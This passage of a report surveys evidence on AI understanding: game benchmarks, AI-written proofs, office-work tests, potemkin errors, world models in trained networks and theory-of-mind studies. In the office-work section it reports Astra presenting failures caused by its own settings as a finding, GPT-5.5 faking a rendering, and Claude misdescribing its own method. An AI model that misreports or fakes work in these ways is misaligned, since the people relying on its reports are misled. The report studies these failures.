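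With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even once they could finish the games. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they solved.

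One of Astra's notes from the game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, empty hands and direction. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs to find a path through a maze, fight guards, avoid patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs are strong evidence of understanding on a model-based account, because they guide Astra's moves and preserve the structure of the game, which makes them much closer to the formula for falling objects than to the table of measurements.

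ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It writes that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic rules and fixed goals. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can often learn a rule by seeing it work once. The games also show when a level is complete, whereas an official who refuses an asylum claim may never find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

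Results are more mixed in Slay the Spire, a less predictable, single-player card game in which chance decides which cards come up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. The game is almost a decade old, and models' training data may include a lot about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested Astra on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the model's success, but the best human players are still well ahead.

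### Proofs of open problems

A model can't remember the answer to a math problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. The proofs show that they can't do the same for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

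A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared the same month. Faisal credits it to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. These results count heavily against the broad version of the "stochastic parrots" claim, that models only recombine what they have read. They also don't depend on anyone's impression of how intelligent a model sounds. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

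However, both problems were unusually well defined. Mathematicians had already stated exactly what a solution had to show, and they could tell a correct proof from a faulty one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in April that reasoning models can automate work when they know enough about the field and the field has an exact way to check answers. The proofs meet both conditions, and the games largely do too. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

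### An attempt to automate an office

Most office work has no such check. Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks based on its staff's work. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research projects. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

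Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees, which it broke down into separate requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure, since a manager would have rejected every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision. In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

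A model can score 65% and still rarely deliver finished work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it would still succeed only about a third of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. Progress can also look sudden. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

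The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

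Eleven tasks from a single organisation are a small sample, and an employee who is unsure can usually ask a question or revise a draft. But larger tests have had similar results. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

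The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Fable 5 still fell short on more than four in five projects, although the agents had up to 24 hours of computing time per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, an image that is supposed to show a 3D design, and the only way to notice was to open the design file and inspect the shapes.

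### Uneven ability

People who work with AI often call its abilities "jagged", because a system may do expert work on one task and poor work on another that seems no harder. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI that matches most human experts on most intellectual work done at a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts.

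That also makes them harder to manage. A checker can look up a false date or a reference to a nonexistent paper, but to catch Astra's mistake with the text limit, someone had to know enough about such experiments to wonder why so many answers were missing. A reader who saw only the finished report might have found its main conclusion interesting without noticing the mistake.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "jagged" an imprecise description. It argues that models do well where developers have trained them on a particular kind of reasoning, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field. The claim about people is too generous, since they often reason badly about medicine or statistics until they have studied them. The claim about models fits much of the evidence, including that models did better on coding than on design at Epoch. If it is correct, developers will close gaps fastest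 where results are easy to check and the work is profitable, and a model's record in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it would judge, say, a family's circumstances.

### Missing understanding, context or memory

When a model fails at office work, it may not understand the work, but it may also lack information that an experienced employee has, or have lost track of something it worked out earlier. The history of ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason not to assume that the model doesn't understand. The set-up held models back considerably, so their July scores didn't prove that they couldn't make sense of a new game.

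To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one thing at a time while using the same model. To test for a memory problem, they can give the model a full record of what it has seen and done, and a way to search it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 whose agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a freely available model and no training on the test games. But Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, so it doesn't show how much the files alone contributed.

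Researchers can test whether a model failed for lack of context by telling it what an experienced colleague would know, or by letting it ask. In the case of Epoch's crowded chart, Fable 5.1 already had many examples of what Epoch wanted. If Epoch wrote down the rule behind its style, perhaps that each chart should make a single point, and Fable then produced clean charts from new data, that would suggest Fable had lacked the unstated rule. But a human designer can infer that rule from examples, so Fable would still be worse than the designer at working out what people want from what they do.

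Missing context probably doesn't explain the failed experiment, since Astra chose the limit itself and the empty answers were in its results. It might have forgotten the limit by the time it wrote the report. Epoch could check by showing the settings and results to a fresh copy of Astra and asking why 22% of the runs returned nothing. A correct answer would mean the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, similar to the errors known as potemkins, in which a model misapplies a concept it can explain. If the fresh copy made the same mistake, and kept making it in experiments with other kinds of fault, that would be much better evidence that the model doesn't understand what such an experiment measures.

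GPT-5.5's faked rendering may not fit any of these explanations. A system could understand what the client wanted and still produce something that only looked right. Better memory or more context might not prevent that.

An agency that wants a model to assess disability claims could use the same method before relying on it. Suppose a faulty upload has left some applicants' medical records blank. A model that repeated Astra's mistake might report that these applicants have nothing wrong with them. Staff could introduce this fault into old claims, see whether the model detects it, and then check whether a fuller record or clearer instructions would have helped.

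## Do models hold concepts the way people do?

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. A correct explanation is less reliable evidence of this ability in language models, which may define a concept correctly and then misapply it in a way that would be strange in a person. The best-known measurements of such errors used models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from late 2026. Researchers examining the inside of neural networks have found representations of game boards, streets and diseases that help produce correct answers. They have also found a network that sometimes fails to use a good representation it has.

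### Keystones and potemkins

An exam covers only a tiny part of what a student might do with a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) explain why a few questions are still enough to test a person's understanding, and what would have to be true for them to be enough to test a model's.

They treat a concept as a rule that divides strings of text into valid and invalid uses. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to the concept of a haiku, including poems and possible definitions. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Only one interpretation, *f*∗, is correct. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, has a different *f* and will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

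People's misunderstandings are few and regular, so an examiner can choose questions that catch them. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *f*∗ on all of them must be *f*∗ itself. The argument about models then runs:

1. Keystone questions show that a person understands a concept, because no misinterpretation in *H* gets all of them right.
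2. Models may have misinterpretations that are not in *H*.
3. Such a misinterpretation could get every keystone question right.
4. Therefore, exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

An exam is valid for models as long as every mistake they can make is one people can make too, even if people also make mistakes that models can't.

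Mancoridis and colleagues call each string a model gets wrong a potemkin if the model answers the keystone questions correctly but doesn't have *f*∗. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" to rhyme with "out". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. It also stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then offered 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2.

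### How often models misapplied what they could define

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the keystone. A model that could define a concept then had to classify examples of it, generate new ones, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate measures their errors in using the concepts they had defined correctly.

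| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs from the others because classification is a yes-or-no task. Someone who guesses gets half of such questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong (0.55 ÷ 2). The doubling makes sense as a comparison with chance, but readers could mistake 0.55 for failure on more than half of the questions. It also hides that the models made more errors when they had to produce something than when they had to judge it.

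A wrong answer might come from a stable misunderstanding, like the belief in 5-8-5 haikus, or from a grasp of the concept that shifts between questions. To tell these apart, the researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, such as a pair of words that almost rhyme, and then asked the same model in a fresh conversation whether the pair was an example. A model with a stable misunderstanding would give consistent answers. The average incoherence score was 0.22, again doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, only 1.5%. But consistent answers can still be wrong. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, and then graded the answers. About a third of o3-mini's grades were not what they should have been.

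The most serious objection is that people can also define things they cannot apply. Students memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium for an exam and then can't find one in a simple game. If that is common, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and some of the errors in the table are ordinary human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They did test a tougher keystone that also required up to four correct classifications, and models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. The result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of asking for definitions, but this test doesn't show how people would do. For the psychological concepts, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases each post showed. Plenty of people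 who understand the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with some of those labels.

The rhyme example is harder to dismiss. A student who can't rhyme usually won't notice that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o recognized this when asked. The example also doesn't fit neatly into the formal framework, because a single function *f* assigns each string one verdict, and GPT-4o's verdict on the rhyme was correct. The problem was that this verdict had no influence on the poem.

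The models are also old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still cites the 2025 study as a sign of shallow understanding, alongside a finding that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. Both findings are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra's understanding.

The closest thing to a re-test is *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which checks whether models follow a definition when the prompt gives a familiar term a new meaning. On 1,244 items, GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, a version of GPT-5.6 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. This task is easier than writing an ABAB poem because the definition is in the prompt and the answer is short. But it still requires a model to apply a stated rule instead of the term's usual meaning, and the best model almost always did. DeepSeek's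 result is a reason not to assume that the model an agency has bought will do as well as the strongest one.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

On an ability-based account, potemkins count against understanding because the ability doesn't extend to new cases. A model can also get the right answer by a method that wouldn't extend to new cases, and its score won't show this. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, each based on one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. The researchers asked three models to produce the final grid and state the rule they had found, then compared those rules with rules given by people.

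OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the grid puzzles when it received them as tables of numbers. People, who saw them as pictures, solved 73%. But for about 27% of its correct answers, o3 gave a rule that missed the intended idea or didn't fit the examples. People did this for about 7% of theirs.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the rarest colours, sorted them by the numbers that stood for them in the prompt, and returned the second. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary. If red were 7 instead of 2, the rule might return a different colour, even though the right answer would be the same.

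The comparison with people is not quite fair. People saw coloured squares, so the numbers that stand for colours could not mislead them, and nobody has checked how people would do with tables of digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from the method it used, although its output grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

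When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them, even with image-analysis tools, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Judging o3 by its grids alone would therefore underestimate, rather than overestimate, how often it had found the rule.

Beger and colleagues did not test newer models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in November, used 1,600 new puzzles but tested only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the right grid 63.5% of the time. It scored 83% on puzzles about finding the centre of something and 33% on puzzles about counting.

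Each puzzle had ten test grids with the same rule, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. That share would have been closer to a model's overall accuracy if the model had always either found the rule and applied it perfectly or missed it altogether. The models must therefore often have found a rule that worked for only some of the grids, or applied the right rule unreliably.

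Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when their rules differed greatly. Puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside" were less likely to be grouped together. So the models had general categories, but mostly not the ones the designers intended.

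### A board, a city and a solar system

Researchers can most easily test model-based accounts in small networks that they train from scratch on one kind of data, because they then know exactly what a correct representation would contain.

The classic case is the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from game transcripts alone. These were lists of moves such as "D3, E3", with no indication that there was a board. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple programs, and these could recover the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts later work which found that even a very simple kind of probe is enough if it classifies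 discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

A probe might pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so the researchers changed the internal numbers to represent a different position. The predicted moves changed accordingly (described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Yuan and Søgaard found board representations in seven other language models they trained on the game (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

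A person who knows where the discs are can also answer other questions about the board, such as who has more discs along the edge. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello training helps a network do the same. They trained networks further on small sets of made-up questions whose answers depended only on the position. If a network uses the position to answer, it should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, gave matching answers at a rate of 0.70 whether or not it had first learned Othello.

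Networks trained to draw the Othello board often produced drawings that contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true position. The networks had apparently learned as much about the board as their original task required. This is a narrow world model, and crediting the networks with a general understanding of Othello positions would be misleading.

#### Streets that do not exist

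Legal moves can also be poor evidence because a program can make them without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should test longer sequences of moves.

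Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using data that covered about 4,600 intersections. Almost 100% of the networks' next turns were legal, and the networks usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers drew the map that the routes implied, it included streets with impossible orientations and others that passed over neighbouring streets. Performance also broke down when the researchers forced detours. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan."

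In September 2026, however, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked more closely at the most accurate of these networks and found an accurate map inside it (*World Modeling in Transformers*). They could read the taxi's intersection from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited those numbers to place the taxi next to its destination, the network's next move usually took it there. They also found something like a compass, which represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

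The network made illegal turns because its record of where it was failed. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long journeys the signal for the current intersection can become so weak that a wrong one takes over, so the network makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely. The original tests exposed this problem because they were harder than the training. Training journeys started 9 moves from the destination, while those used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away.

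The original networks that learned from other kinds of route may have worse maps than this one. Whether a driver has a bad map or makes mistakes with a good one matters little to a passenger who ends up in the wrong street, but it matters a lot for the question of understanding. People who know a city well also get lost, and we don't usually conclude that they had no conception of it. The reconstructed map was evidence about the network's behaviour, and it was a mistake to infer from it what the network had represented.

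#### Orbits without gravity

The third experiment tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws, which are more fundamental than Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on planets to predict the rest, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions.

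The true force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program produced cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. Each of the other samples gave a different wrong formula. But a model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time. The transformer could therefore predict orbits very well without having anything like a single law of gravity.

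In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned which intervals were close together. Because it couldn't measure distance reliably, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

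Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it formed representations of Newtonian forces. The limit kept the network from using the whole curve, but Newton's laws still allow a prediction, because over short time steps they determine a planet's next position from its current and previous ones. The researchers chose this limit knowing which law they were looking for. The result shows that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, but not that one would find an unknown law without such help.

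None of these three networks is a general language model. Claude and GPT were trained on many explanations of gravity, so the orbit experiment is poor evidence about whether they understand it. But it does show that a network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law, which is a reason for caution in fields where nobody knows the right law to check against.

### When an explanation describes a different method

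Some methods for examining small networks also work on commercial models, though less completely. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses two results from Anthropic researchers that support different conclusions. Both concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024.

In the first example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, which is the right answer if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named the condition, but the researchers found that Claude represented it internally as a step between the symptoms and the answer. When they suppressed this representation, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of another disease it had represented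 as a possibility. For this one question, Claude's answer depended on a link between symptoms and disease much like the one a doctor would use.

The second is about how Claude added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which it hadn't used.

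People also misdescribe their own thinking. Queloz and Beckmann note that those who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often find they can't explain it. Still, a pupil who explains carrying has normally learned to add that way, so a teacher can use the explanation to predict how the pupil will do other sums. Separate mechanisms may have produced Claude's sum and its explanation, so the quality of one is weak evidence about the other.

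Queloz and Beckmann think that this also explains potemkins. In their view, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a language model's answers, and a sound one may stay inactive or be overridden by a worse one. They cite an experiment on balancing brackets in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. If GPT-4o's rhyme error had this cause, the model had the concept of a rhyme but failed to apply it. That would count as partial understanding on a model-based account, but it would matter less to someone who cares only whether the poem rhymes. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because nobody has examined what happened inside GPT-4o when it chose "soft".

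### Why such errors are hard to foresee

Suppose a trainee at a benefits office wrongly believes that children stop counting as dependants at 16, when the correct age is 18. The trainee gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A supervisor who checks 100 of the 1,000 at random can expect to find about two of the errors, will see that both involve families with a child of 16 or 17, and can then easily find the other 18. In the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, this works because *H*, the set of ways people interpret a concept, is small, so a couple of wrong answers are enough to identify *f*, the trainee's interpretation.

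Suppose a model also gets 20 cases wrong, although it can state the rule about dependants perfectly. The two errors the supervisor finds may have nothing visible in common. They might depend on the wording of a letter or the order of the documents, much as Claude's rule for the coloured squares depended on the numbers in the prompt. The supervisor can correct those two cases but doesn't know where to look for the rest.

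Experience with one model may not help much in predicting another's mistakes. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), which tested chatbots on physics, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer every time to a question about combining velocities, while Gemini 3 Flash was right almost every time. GPT-5.2 wasn't simply worse at physics than people, since it answered a question about a pendulum in free fall correctly 60% of the time, compared with about 31% for students. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to fail at different points in the same task, though with only five attempts each.

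Model errors sometimes follow a pattern. GPT-5.2's mistake about velocities was perfectly regular, and anyone who had seen it could have predicted it next time. The taxi network's errors also became predictable once Beckmann and colleagues had found their cause, since they were concentrated late in long journeys that were still far from their destination. But a supervisor can't rely on knowledge of how people go wrong to guess where such errors will occur. A supervisor can also ask the trainee how they decided a case, and the answer will probably mention the age of 16. A model asked the same question might describe the correct rule even in a case where it had not followed it.

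## How well do current systems understand people, norms and moral questions?

An official deciding whether a child can stay with her parents has to work out what the parents know and believe, what people around them would consider normal, and what matters morally in their case. Language models do well on many tests of these abilities. The best ones can keep track of who knows what in a simple game, and several can predict how Americans rate everyday behaviour more accurately than almost any individual American can. They do much worse on how norms differ between societies. On moral dilemmas, models from 2024 often changed their advice when researchers only swapped which option counted as "yes".

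### Who knows what

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and intend. In the classic test for children, a character watches someone put a toy in a box and then leaves the room. While she is away, someone else moves the toy to a basket. The child is asked where the character will look for the toy when she comes back. A child who says "in the basket" has not yet separated the character's belief from the facts.

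*Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people on standard tests of understanding other people's minds. GPT-4 matched them on false beliefs, did at least as well on irony and hints, and did worse only at recognising a faux pas. The paper also cites a result in which six models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. But the models' training data probably includes the standard tests and many stories about people who act on false beliefs, so a model might predict how such a story continues without tracking anyone's beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues found that only 34% of 41 freely available models were sensitive to what a character could know.

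Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models with a text game in which they had to act on what characters believe instead of describing it. The player, a teammate called B and one or two opponents see objects go into a bag, a box or a basket, and some characters leave the room while others move things around. One character then has to name what is in one container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can do nothing, or can lose half a point to tell someone something or ask for information. Suppose B has to name what is in the box, but saw a ball go in and left before another character replaced it with a banana. Telling B about the banana gains half a point overall, but if B already knows, it loses half a point.

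When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest matched the human players at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at noticing that its own information might be out of date and that it should ask B. With reasoning, the best models were almost perfect at everything. Accuracy fell when the characters' beliefs changed more often, whereas extra irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered without reasoning. This suggests that those models were tracking beliefs and were not just confused by longer stories. Ackerman had only ten human players, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, and he uses them only to show that people can play the game.

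Conversations in which people come and go are harder. FANToM, a test from 2023, has several kinds of question about each gap in someone's knowledge, and on its strictest measure a model must answer every question about a scenario correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a partial re-run in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for the graduate students in the original study. In one error, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if a man who joined a conversation late had heard a story told before he arrived. Some of the test's answers are doubtful, though. In one scenario, a speaker greets Nina as "Elena", the name of someone who had heard about his family's New Year tradition. The model answered that he believes Nina knows about the tradition, which is a sensible reading but was marked wrong.

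### Knowing a belief and using it

In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether her behaviour is reasonable. GPT-3.5 predicted the characters' behaviour correctly 7.6% of the time, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 84.1%.

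Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same test to three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, because each question has two options, so the model was making a consistent mistake, probably predicting what characters would do if they knew what the reader knows. Reminding the model of the character's mental state in the prompt raised accuracy to 63.2%. Like many potemkins, the error came at least partly from failing to use knowledge the model had. Worked examples improved behaviour prediction about as much, but they lowered the model's accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

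This mistake could easily occur in a benefits office. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because the notice went to her old address. The notice is in her file, so a model that confuses what is in the file with what she knew would conclude that she was careless. Given their results in Ackerman's game, the leading models are probably much less prone to this than Llama-3.1-8B, but Saxena and colleagues did not test the leading models.

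A written story also makes the task easier for the model, because the writer has already picked out what matters. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used short videos of social interaction instead, and found that vision models differed markedly from people in judging whether two people were facing each other or interacting. The paper, which examined more than 350 vision models, suggests that people rely on the position of bodies in three dimensions and that most vision models miss this information.

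In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), five people watched videos and tried to predict whether someone would interact with a robot. They averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and models that process both images and language did worse. When people saw only moving stick figures, they scored 0.57, which still beat every model trained on the same figures. Some of the models were very small, with about a billion weights, and there seems to be no comparable video test of the leading models of late 2026. Until there is one, a good score on written cases is weak evidence that a model could watch a recorded interview and notice that a child keeps looking at her father before answering.

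### Acknowledging a false belief

A psychiatrist needs to record that a patient believes the neighbours are poisoning him, whether or not they are. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can keep a person's belief apart from the facts, using 13,000 questions written from 1,000 statements, half of them false. In the most revealing task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is yes even when X is false.

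*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) tested 24 models. On questions about what a user believes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

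However, the same models could attribute false beliefs to other people. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that when newer models were asked what another person believes, their accuracy dropped by only 1.6% if the belief was false. Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025) reports that they answered correctly for 95% of other people's false beliefs and 62.6% of the user's. A system with no concept of false belief would presumably fail in both cases.

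Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, offer a better explanation, which is that models asked whether a user believes something often check whether it is true instead. They tested ten open models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones when the belief was expressed with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt". When models checked the facts in their written reasoning, they answered correctly about false claims 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they didn't.

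That comparison alone doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also told the models not to fact-check. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", this raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore do the task but tended to mistake it for fact-checking. Even when told not to fact-check, they still got about one answer in five wrong, and that instruction could also stop a model from correcting a user who needs correcting. The study included models from 2026, but no closed ones such as GPT or Claude.

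An agency could tell a model to record a person's beliefs without judging them, but only if someone realised the instruction was needed. In an asylum interview, the officer has to establish both what the applicant feared and whether the danger was real. A summary that silently replaced "she believed the police were looking for her" with the account in the records would leave out what she feared.

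### Predicting what people find appropriate

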